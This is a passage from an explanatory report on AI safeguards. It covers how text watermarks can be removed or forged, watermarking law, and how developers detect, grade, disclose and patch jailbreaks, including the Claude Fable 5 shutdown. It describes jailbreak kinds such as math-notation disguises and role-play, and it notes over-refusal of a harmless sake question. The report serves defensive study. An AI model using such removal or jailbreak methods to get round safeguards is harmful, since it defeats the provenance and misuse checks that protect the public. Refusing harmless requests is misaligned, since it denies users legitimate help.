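Zhang and colleagues prove that strong watermarks are impossible, given two assumptions about the attacker. A watermark is strong, in their sense, if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark survives only certain kinds of change, such as copying and pasting or a limited number of edits.

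One assumption is that the attacker can tell whether an altered answer is still as good as the original. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. Repeating these changes must also be able to lead to any other good answer without taking too long.

The proof then relies on the need to avoid false alarms. A usable detector must hardly ever flag text that the marked model did not write, so marked answers can make up only a small fraction of all the good answers to a request. An attacker who moves at random among the good answers for long enough will almost certainly end up at an unmarked one. If the detector wrongly flags at most 1% of unmarked answers, the attacker should succeed about 99% of the time. Lowering the false-alarm rate protects honest writers, but it also makes the attacker more likely to succeed. The attacker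 doesn't need to have the key or know which watermarking method the developer used.

The attacker also doesn't have to preserve the meaning. A student who wants to hide the use of AI can submit a different essay that would get the same grade. Fewer versions would work for someone forging a particular letter. But the developer also needs a choice of versions to embed a watermark, so this limit makes the text harder to mark too. If a question has only one correct answer, neither the attacker nor the developer has another version to use.

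The assumption about judging quality looks safe. A model that can write a good answer can usually recognise one, and Zhang and colleagues expected this to become easier as models improved. The assumption about small changes is more disputable. An attacker may be able to reach some good answers only by passing through bad ones, and making enough changes to remove the watermark could take a long time. The theorem rules out a permanent watermark, but we can't use it to predict how long a real one will last because it doesn't specify how many hours or dollars an attacker would need.

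Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on three published text watermarks. Average z-scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5, and from 3.5 to 0.7. Another model, acting as judge, only slightly preferred the original texts, but it rated only the cases where the attack had worked. The watermarked text came from a small 2023 model. The experiment shows that the assumptions can hold well enough in practice for ordinary prose, but not that they hold for every kind of output.

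Weak watermarks are still useful, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Such marks can help developers keep AI-generated text out of training data, and they make cheating and disinformation less convenient. Suppose that nine in ten people who pass off AI text as their own make no attempt to disguise it. A watermark that was very easy to remove would still expose most of them if their texts were long enough. How useful that is depends on who does the harm. Catching the careless majority solves much of the problem in a school, but in an election a few careful forgers may do more harm than everyone else.

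Farid and Tobac both told 404 Media that companies should keep using watermarks even though people can remove them. Farid also expected someone to release a comparable video model without such safeguards. Models without watermarks may be a more serious limit than removal, because a person with a good open-weight model can produce unmarked text from the start. Dathathri and colleagues concede that watermarks are difficult to enforce on open-weight models.

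### Forged and misleading marks

Removing a watermark lets AI-generated content pass as human work, while forging one could discredit a genuine photograph or make a company's model appear to have written a threat. Dathathri and colleagues list forgery and theft of the watermark's pattern among the weaknesses researchers are still working on.

Making a watermark harder to remove may not make it harder to forge, and can make it easier. A text watermark that survives moderate editing also survives an edit that reverses the meaning of a sentence, so the detector will correctly find the mark on a text that says something the model never wrote. Signed metadata is easy to strip off but hard to forge without the signing key, because the signature no longer matches if anyone changes the content. This is a good reason to use both on files that can carry them.

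Forgery may also do wider damage than removal. Removing a watermark hides the origin of one text or image, but once people know that watermarks can be forged, anyone accused because of a watermark can say it was forged.

Watermarks can mislead even when nobody is cheating. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases could be marked as AI text if press officers used Claude to tidy up, translate or format them. The risk is small for light proofreading, because the mark attaches only to words the model chooses, and a few corrections are usually too little to detect. Translation carries a real risk because the model chooses every word. A detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* accordingly treats a detected mark as a sign that Claude may have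 processed the content, and warns that the content may have changed since; a missing mark is even weaker evidence of a text's origin.

### Public and restricted detectors

The developer must also decide who may use the detector. If everyone can use it, readers can check pictures they doubt, but attackers can also test whether they have successfully removed or forged a watermark. Restricting access denies attackers that help, but it also leaves most readers unable to check pictures.

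A developer who publishes detection software lets people run it in private as often as they like. Offering detection as an online service instead allows the developer to limit the number of checks and look for suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of slightly different versions of the same image. These restrictions only slow attackers down, since the proof by Zhang and colleagues applies even to attackers who never see the detector.

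Anthropic says its free checker for signed metadata in files is open to anyone, while its text detector is open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses that need to check their own output. Signed metadata is better suited to a public checker because knowing that a signature is valid does not help anyone forge another.

Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a company can comply fully with European law while a person who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The objection is strongest for text, where the public may have no detector. People can usually check an image, but they first have to suspect something and then find the right company's tool.

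### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California's AI disclosure rules also took effect on 2 August (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

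| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | Those offering generative AI systems in the EU | Those with more than one million monthly visitors or users |
| Content covered | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
| Hidden or machine-readable mark | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Detector | Free to use, but providers may restrict access for plain text | Free and public |
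| Expected durability | "Robust", as far as technically feasible | "Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out the details of the European approach. The code is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), but the legal duty applies whether or not a company signs. By 18 November 2026, the section for providers had 103 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic (European Commission, 2026).

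Signatories generally have to put both signed metadata and a hidden watermark on images, audio, video and documents. Plain text needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs none. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms quality only in texts below that threshold, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era*. The threshold also suits detection, since a short watermarked text has a low z-score even when nobody has edited it.

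The code's durability requirements are stricter for ordinary handling than for deliberate attacks. Signatories must ensure that their marks, taken together, withstand compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, repeated translation, and printing followed by scanning. For deliberate removal and forgery, they must choose plausible threats and measure how well their marks resist them. The code sets no minimum detection rate for ordinary handling or for attacks. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may test against their own, subject to review by the authorities. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one's marks are much weaker than the other's.

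The code allows providers to restrict text detectors to verified experts until better methods arrive, on the grounds that text watermarks are less dependable and their results could mislead the public. It also requires any replacement detector to recognise content that carries the older marks. This is sensible for readers, but it makes a leaked key hard to retire. A provider can use a new key for new content, but its detector must still look for the old one. Each extra key also adds false alarms. A detector that checks ten keys, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, will wrongly flag nearly 1% of unmarked texts.

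California's standard is worded much more strictly, but it applies only as far as is technically feasible. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) applies the phrase "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the visible mark that providers must offer as an option, and TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that it also covers the compulsory hidden mark. The mark on Sora 2's videos, which predated the rules, would plainly have failed this test without the feasibility limit. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a permanent mark is not feasible, so the limit may matter more in practice than the standard.

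The chairs of the European working group on marking described the European and Californian rules as aligned, in a statement quoted in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). The rules are similar for images, video and audio, but California's act doesn't cover text, where watermarks are weakest.

Neither set of rules works well for open-weight models. Under the European code, signatories must forbid users to tamper with metadata marks, but providers of open-source systems need only advise against it in their documentation. California will go further from 1 January 2027, when it will bar sites that host generative AI systems from knowingly offering any that don't place the required marks (Mayer Brown, 2025). This may make such models harder to find, but it won't stop people from disabling the marks on a copy they have downloaded.

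## What defenders do after a safeguard is defeated

When a safeguard fails, its developer has to detect the failure, judge how serious it is, and repair the safeguard without blocking too many honest users. The developer may also act against the people who exploited the failure. Retraining a small classifier can now take less than a day, but the other steps can take much longer. In June 2026, a dispute over one narrow jailbreak kept a leading AI model offline for more than two weeks.

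### Learning of the break

Developers find some jailbreaks by reviewing their own records. A check that runs during a conversation has to be fast and use little compute, but a later review can use a larger model or human analysts if the company still has the conversation. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that this policy has a real downside with customers, but defends it as a way to study and stop jailbreaks.

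Defenders have trouble knowing what to look for after a successful jailbreak, because the classifier has already failed to flag the exchange. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that detects jailbreaks by their effect instead of their wording. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the request from the text around it and checks whether the same text also gets the model to answer other harmful requests. It caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts. On two kinds of automated attack absent from the original data, it caught 51% and 79% of successful attempts, compared with 10% and 14% for a conventional detector. But on a large service, wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts would produce far too many false alarms for analysts to read one by one.

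Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, deals with this by grouping similar conversations. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how its system scores each conversation by its average distance from the ten most similar training examples:

s(x) = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cos(x, xᵢ))

Here x and xᵢ are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the conversation and of each example, and the cosine is close to 1 when the meanings are similar. The system keeps any conversation that scores higher than 99% of the training examples, and alerts staff once a group of similar conversations reaches 30. A rare but serious kind of misuse could stay below 30 for a long time. The score is also meant to find new harmful subjects, not new disguises for old ones. Sangfor relies on staff to collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests, research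 papers and online forums.

Developers also depend on outsiders to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that most developers make reporting needlessly difficult. Both have found and reported jailbreaks, and Gleave heads FAR.AI. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any defined route for reports. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the route is a bug bounty. Researchers must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and let the company grade their findings by criteria they can't see. The agreements cover even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and may prevent a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

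Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs users to feedback buttons, which offer no way to describe a method. SpaceXAI provides an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

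Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may have a legal motive for ignoring reports, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue them for negligence. This is speculation, and reports could also go unanswered because a team is overstretched.

They would replace permanent secrecy with the older custom in computer security, where researchers keep a flaw quiet for a few months while the company fixes it, and then publish. The comparison is imperfect because correcting the code usually removes a software flaw for good, whereas attackers can often adapt a published jailbreak to get past the patch. Their proposal mostly avoids this problem because researchers would publish only a general account and share full details with governments and other affected developers.

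They also want an independent clearinghouse that would pass each report to every affected company and publish how long fixes take. CERT/CC, a coordination centre, has handled software flaws in roughly this way since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though developers can choose whether to respond. Published repair times would especially help researchers estimate how long systems stay exposed, because few people outside the companies know them.

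### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

A company can't treat every reported jailbreak as an emergency. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) notes that the industry had no agreed way to grade jailbreaks, so there was no common basis for developers to decide which to fix first or for governments to decide when to intervene. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks, with feedback from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

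The level depends on the sum of four scores: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort they need to turn it into a working attack, and how easily they could obtain it. Anthropic lets reviewers raise the resulting level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but never lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' existing capabilities gets a 0 regardless of the other scores.

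Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have rated as severe, but one that does so today rates 0 because every security scanner can already detect the flaw.

This way of grading makes sense for a single company, because blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere achieves little. It works less well when every company does it. If the same jailbreak works on two companies' models, each company can point to the other's model and give the jailbreak a 0. Neither then fixes it, although attackers would lose the capability if both did. One badly protected model could lower the standard for every company, and FAR.AI found that two of the four leading models it tested were easy to break.

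Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale but want independent experts to hear appeals. A developer that advertises how well its models resist red teams has a reason to grade successful jailbreaks as minor.

### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

A disagreement about severity led to the first US government order limiting the release of a leading AI model. The order covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

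| Date in 2026 (US Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials about a jailbreak of Fable |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic a 90-minute deadline |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington end without agreement |
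| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable returns |

Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable, and the company promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that news of the jailbreak reached the government almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they urged him to speak to the Treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

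Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw the model as a threat to national security. The order that followed barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using either model. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users less than five hours after receiving the order.

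The jailbreak had led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could also write the exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

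If they are right, the jailbreak would score 0 on Anthropic's scale. But Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, ran the comparison itself and gave Moussouris the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 handles the request instead, so honest users still get an answer. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

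The 18 days between the order and its removal include the negotiations, so they do not measure how long the repair took. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the government, especially on access by foreign nationals. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak unlocked only a borderline task, it did not end Fable's window of effectiveness. The company said that, as of 30 June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable.

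After the dispute, Anthropic opened a new channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and can publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference in coverage to outside pressure, since the risk from such weapons is no smaller than the cyber risk.

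### How quickly developers can patch a classifier

By 2024, attackers had publicly broken many new defences within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed that developers concentrate on repairing defences quickly instead of trying to build one that never fails. The researchers simulated this by showing a defence a few successful examples of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations on each kind as training material for the defence. Retraining a classifier that checks requests before they reach the main model worked best of the five methods they compared.

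After one example of each kind of attack, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of similar attempts by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions it had not seen by a factor of more than 15. A jailbreak that used to work half the time would work about 0.2% of the time unmodified and about 3% with modifications. Much of the benefit came from the extra variations. Without them, the attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Refusals of harmless requests hardly rose.

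Peng and colleagues counted examples rather than hours, and assumed that the developer would notice the first successful jailbreaks. They also chose the modifications in advance, whereas real attackers would study the patched system for weak points. They acknowledge that fast patching may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm. It is more useful when misuse takes many exchanges, or when people first try a jailbreak on something trivial, because the developer then has time to react.

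Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date without retraining. They collected 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless prompts covering February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They then retrained it every week using its own past decisions as labels, so nobody had to label new examples by hand. With the false alarm rate fixed at 0.1%, the unchanged detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Retraining on human labels did no better.

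This worked only because the detector started with a month of human labels. When Piet and colleagues gave it one week of labels and retrained it monthly, it missed 4.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 4.5% for a detector that never retrained, both at a false alarm rate of 0.3%. It was probably training on examples it had mislabeled.

The error rates would probably also be higher against real adversaries. Piet and colleagues made 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks by combining texts drawn at random from a set of only 76 on one website with different harmful requests, so the detector saw the same texts repeatedly. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. Defences that Nasr and colleagues tested went from stopping nearly all attacks to stopping almost none when the attacks were adapted to them. So even if a detector loses accuracy slowly as popular jailbreaks change, it may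 fail quickly once someone studies it.

Sangfor has since automated most of this work for a commercial product. Staff confirm a new threat and prepare at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. AI agents then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, in about five hours and spend another three checking and selecting them. Retraining the classifier takes another six hours. The total is 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs a second round, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did the work. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a less common language, and staff took over.

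The 90 minutes that officials gave Anthropic would not have been enough for even this process. In that time, Anthropic could at most have made its existing filters stricter or shut the model down.

Sangfor's 16 hours also leave out the time before anyone notices the problem, so a company that is slow to detect jailbreaks would gain more from better monitoring than from faster retraining.

### Whether a patch covers more than the reported attack

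Ming and colleagues released six successive versions of Sangfor's classifier, each trained on one more threat than the last, and tested every version on all six threats. The table reports F1, a standard measure with a maximum of 100 that combines the share of harmful requests the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Threat, in order of patching | Original classifier | Just before its own patch | Just after its own patch | Final version |
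|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territorial claims | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

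Each patch worked well on its own threat but helped much less with later ones. Five rounds of patching against other threats raised the score for mathematical disguises by 11 points, and the round aimed at them added another 28. Patches did help against other versions of the same trick. On three attacks Sangfor reproduced from other researchers' papers, the final classifier scored between 92 and 97. Earlier gains also lasted, because Sangfor retrains from scratch each time on examples kept from every round. This should make it harder for attackers to reuse old jailbreaks.

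A patch can reduce the number of harmless requests a classifier blocks without letting more harmful ones through. The original classifier caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but blocked 67% of harmless ones. After the patch, it caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. One likely reason is that the training examples included harmless requests in the same style, so the classifier could no longer rely on style alone.

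A patch that matches only the wording of known attacks is easier to get round. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, automatically written text filters stopped repeats of a jailbreak almost as well as the retrained classifier did, but were clearly worse at stopping modified versions.

Developers can detect this weakness before release if they test with examples that played no part in designing the patch. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that uses all variants from one attack campaign either to design the patch or to test it, but not both. Otherwise, near-copies of the examples used in the design would appear in the test and make the patch look more general than it is. In this system, the program that proposes a patch also cannot approve it. Outsiders can check a patch too, though a configuration problem prevented the AI Security Institute from checking the one for GPT-5.5.

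*GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead proposes a system that looks for newly published jailbreaks every week or month and updates itself without human involvement. That could speed up the response to public jailbreaks but would not help with those that criminals keep to themselves. An attacker might also publish misleading examples for the system to learn from. Sangfor still has a person confirm each threat, partly to make such poisoning harder.

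Over longer periods, many old jailbreaks become less effective. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates were generally lower on newer models in the same family. Some smaller models also resisted well, but often only because they couldn't follow the jailbreak's complicated instructions.

A new model does not always fix a known jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that a jailbreak published on social media for DeepSeek's V3.2 still worked, unchanged, on the later V4-Pro. V4-Pro refused every harmful request that FAR.AI's testers made directly, but it complied every time they used the jailbreak, and the attack took about 15 minutes of effort. The testers used DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could have added a classifier to block the public jailbreak, so this failure can't be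 blamed on the release of the model's weights.

V4-Pro did much better on a standard test. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers across all the systems from 11.08% to 18.65%, but V4-Pro gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. The most likely explanation is that the benchmark's attacks were poorly suited to this model. The two tests must also have used different plain requests or different standards for an unsafe answer, because V4-Pro gave some unsafe answers to the benchmark's plain requests and none to FAR.AI's. FAR.AI's test is the better guide to whether DeepSeek had fixed a known jailbreak, because it tried that exact jailbreak.

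### Bans, identity checks and restricted access

A developer can also ban the people who misuse its model. A ban is less final than the raids on bomb networks in Iraq, because a banned user is still free and knows how to jailbreak a model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Closing one member's account would not undo that training.

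Banned users may give up, come back under another name, or move to a different model. Counting bans can't show which of these is most common. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts in each of two consecutive months. If the second thousand all belong to new people, the first bans may have worked perfectly. But they could also belong to the same people as before, and then the first bans did little more than delay them. To tell the difference, the company would have to link accounts to people, and it still wouldn't see those who had moved to a competitor or an open-weight model.

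Individual cases show that attackers can realistically move to another model. The Spanish-speaking hacker in the Talos logs switched to an uncensored model after repeated refusals, and a ban would presumably have had the same effect. People with less skill or determination may well give up instead, but they leave no logs on another service.

Identity checks make it harder for banned users to come back, but checking everyone is difficult at the scale of a public AI service. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and it could not reliably check even their nationality. Nationality is also a poor test of intent, since checking it would have kept out foreign defenders and let in American criminals.

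Developers increasingly limit access to the most dangerous capabilities to users they already know. Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 partner organisations, then to about 40 more American software companies. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, write that the government later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. The government suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

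A list of approved users makes bans more effective, because an organisation that loses access cannot simply return under an invented name. But each added organisation brings more employee accounts that someone could steal or misuse, and the pressure to add organisations is strong when the tool also helps defenders find flaws in their own software. OpenAI says it can reserve the most sensitive capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models for trusted defenders. Better identity checks could also reduce false alarms. Anthropic says it aims to block all Fable users from tasks such as developing exploits until it has better ways to recognise legitimate professionals.

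Strict enforcement can also discourage the people who report jailbreaks. Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its developer's terms of use, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the legal protections for security researchers may not clearly apply. If a developer bans everyone who probes its safeguards, honest researchers may stop looking, or may publish what they find without telling the developer first.

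### Open-weight models after release

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because the model ran only on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. DeepSeek cannot recall the copies of V4-Pro that people have downloaded, so a jailbreak for released weights can work indefinitely, as Struppek and colleagues point out.

Open-weight models also reduce what a government gains by shutting down a hosted one. In Anthropic's tests after the shutdown, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the exploit code that had worried officials. Attackers who can download a comparable model lose only what the hosted one does better. A shutdown can still be useful, since Mythos-level capabilities went well beyond those in Amazon's report.

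A user who has a model's weights can try any jailbreak in private and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to build safeguards into the weights before release and make them survive tampering.

Some researchers have tried to change a finished model so that it can no longer produce harmful answers. One method, representation rerouting, redirects the internal activity that leads to such answers. Peng and colleagues note that it substantially improved resistance but that attackers publicly broke it within hours of its release. Attackers who can retrain the model have even more options.

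*Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for starting earlier, by filtering dangerous material out of the text a model first learns from. The aim is to keep the model from acquiring knowledge that refusal training would only teach it not to use. An attacker who removes the refusals from a filtered model would still have to find the missing material and teach it to the model. That takes more skill than copying a jailbreak, and someone who already knows which documents to collect needs less help from the model.

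Filtering has limits that more careful work cannot fully remove. A user can paste a technical document into the conversation or connect the model to a search engine, and a capable model may be able to reason from what it reads. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. A developer may be able to leave out specialised material on making a pathogen more dangerous without making the model much less useful in general. Computer security is harder, because a model that is good at writing and repairing software will also know a lot about how software fails.

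A developer also has to decide what to filter before the main training begins, so filtering can't respond to a danger that people discover after release. It can only improve the next model, which then has to do without the newly identified material. How well filtering works also depends on other developers. If ten companies filter their training data and an eleventh releases an equally capable model without filtering, attackers can use the eleventh model. Filtering would still delay attackers if the unfiltered model came out later or was less capable.

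## What each side pays

Patches, bans and filtered training data make misuse more expensive for attackers but seldom impossible, and they cost the defender money too. The usual comparisons are lopsided. They set bombs costing a few hundred dollars against defences costing tens of billions, or a jailbreak costing less than $60 against safeguards that took more than a year to build. They often mix up several different costs by comparing the price of one attack with the budget for a whole defence.

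### Four separate costs

Attackers pay to find the first way round a defence, and then pay again each time they use it. If finding a method costs F and each use costs r, attackers who use it n times between them pay an average of

F/n + r

A jailbreak that costs $14,200 to find and nothing to reuse costs $142 per person if 100 people use it, or $14.20 if 1,000 do. A developer who patches it quickly limits how many people can use it, which raises the cost per person even if the jailbreak was no harder to find. The old DeepSeek jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues tried on the newer V4-Pro cost them almost nothing, because someone else had already found and published it. Bombs are different because bombers have to buy parts for each one and somebody has to risk planting it.

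The defender has to build a defence and then run it. Running it uses computing power, such as the overhead of a classifier, and burdens people who have done nothing wrong. These demands grow with all use of the system, not just misuse. Shell writes that in Iraq and Afghanistan, troops swept roads slowly on foot or drove through farmers' fields to avoid bombs, 12-foot concrete walls divided Baghdad, and Afghan farmers ran short of fertiliser.

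AI safeguards hinder honest users when models refuse their requests. When Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked Claude Fable 5 how brewers ferment sake, the system treated this as a biology question and handed it to an older model, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Cognitive Revolution's notes to an interview with him. Safety researchers run into the same problem. FAR.AI's team had to use open-weight models to check its test questions because proprietary models often refused.

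### A $265 bomb and a $525,000 vehicle

Shell points out that a $265 device could disable a $525,000 armoured vehicle, a ratio of about one to 2,000. But $265 pays for one attack, which may well fail, while the vehicle protects several people on every patrol until something destroys it. If one bomb in ten disabled a vehicle, the bombers would spend $2,650 per disabled vehicle.

The defenders also spent far more in total. Insurgents in Afghanistan planted about 80,000 recorded bombs between 2006 and 2014. At Shell's price, the parts would have cost about $21 million, while Trebbi and colleagues put American spending on defences at $80 billion or more. The $21 million leaves out wages, smuggling and the bombers who died or went to prison, but even a hundred times as much would be less than 3% of $80 billion. Whether the defences were worth buying depends on how much harm they prevented and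 what else the money could have done, which neither ratio measures.

The price of a bomb is more useful for judging whether defences put bombers off. By Shell's figures, insurgents in Iraq at first needed five attacks to cause one casualty, and later 20. The devices for one casualty therefore cost

5 × $265 = $1,325 at first, and 20 × $265 = $5,300 later

The defence had become four times as effective, but the bombers' bill for parts had risen by less than $4,000. The true rise was probably smaller, because bombs became cheaper during the wars while armour, jammers and detectors became more expensive. Lieutenant General Metz had wanted to make bombing so costly and risky that insurgents "would move on to something else", but an extra $4,000 was unlikely to achieve that. The raids on bomb networks probably did more, because they threatened the bombers.

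### The return on $80 billion

Trebbi and colleagues also estimated what the money bought. They began with their figure of 849 casualty-causing attacks avoided and valued a soldier's life at $10 million. If each attack would have hurt one person, the return is

(849 × $10 million) / $80 billion ≈ 11%

They think 1.5 casualties per attack is more realistic, which raises the return to about 16%. Each avoided attack cost about $94 million on either assumption. They call these figures "conjectures", and the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

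The most doubtful assumption is that the Afghan police can stand in for coalition troops. The police did more dangerous work, and they may also have suffered from the coalition's own defences. The Taliban built bigger charges to destroy armoured vehicles, and a bigger charge is even worse for a policeman in a pickup truck. Without the armour, the bombs might have stayed smaller. Both problems would make 849 too high.

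However, the method could also miss most of the benefit. It measures only how far the trends for police and troops diverged after 2006, so it leaves out protection that worked equally well throughout the period. If 30% of the explosions that hit coalition troops caused a casualty, and the figure without their equipment would have been 75%, as it was for Afghan soldiers without coalition support, then the equipment would have prevented some 6,750 casualty-causing attacks out of about 15,000 explosions. The return would be 84%, eight times the earlier estimate, because of the change in comparison alone. This is surely too generous, since those Afghan soldiers differed from coalition troops in more than equipment, and some of the coalition's armour predated the spending.

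The cost is also uncertain. Trebbi and colleagues mention about $4 billion a year for counter-bomb research and $50 billion for bomb-resistant vehicles. Nine years of research plus the vehicles comes to $86 billion, close to their total of $80 billion, but the vehicles went to Iraq as well as Afghanistan. If only half of the $80 billion was for Afghanistan, the return doubles to 21%.

Treating every casualty as a death, by contrast, raises the estimated return. Shell counts more than 3,500 Americans killed by bombs in the two wars and more than 30,000 wounded, so only about one casualty in ten died. Counting deaths alone, preventing 849 casualties would be worth about $0.9 billion, a return of 1% before adding the value of preventing many serious injuries. The calculation also leaves out bombs that troops found before they exploded and any military advantage from using the roads. It supports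 the view that each avoided casualty was very expensive, but 11% is only one estimate in a very wide range.

### The dispute over mine-resistant vehicles

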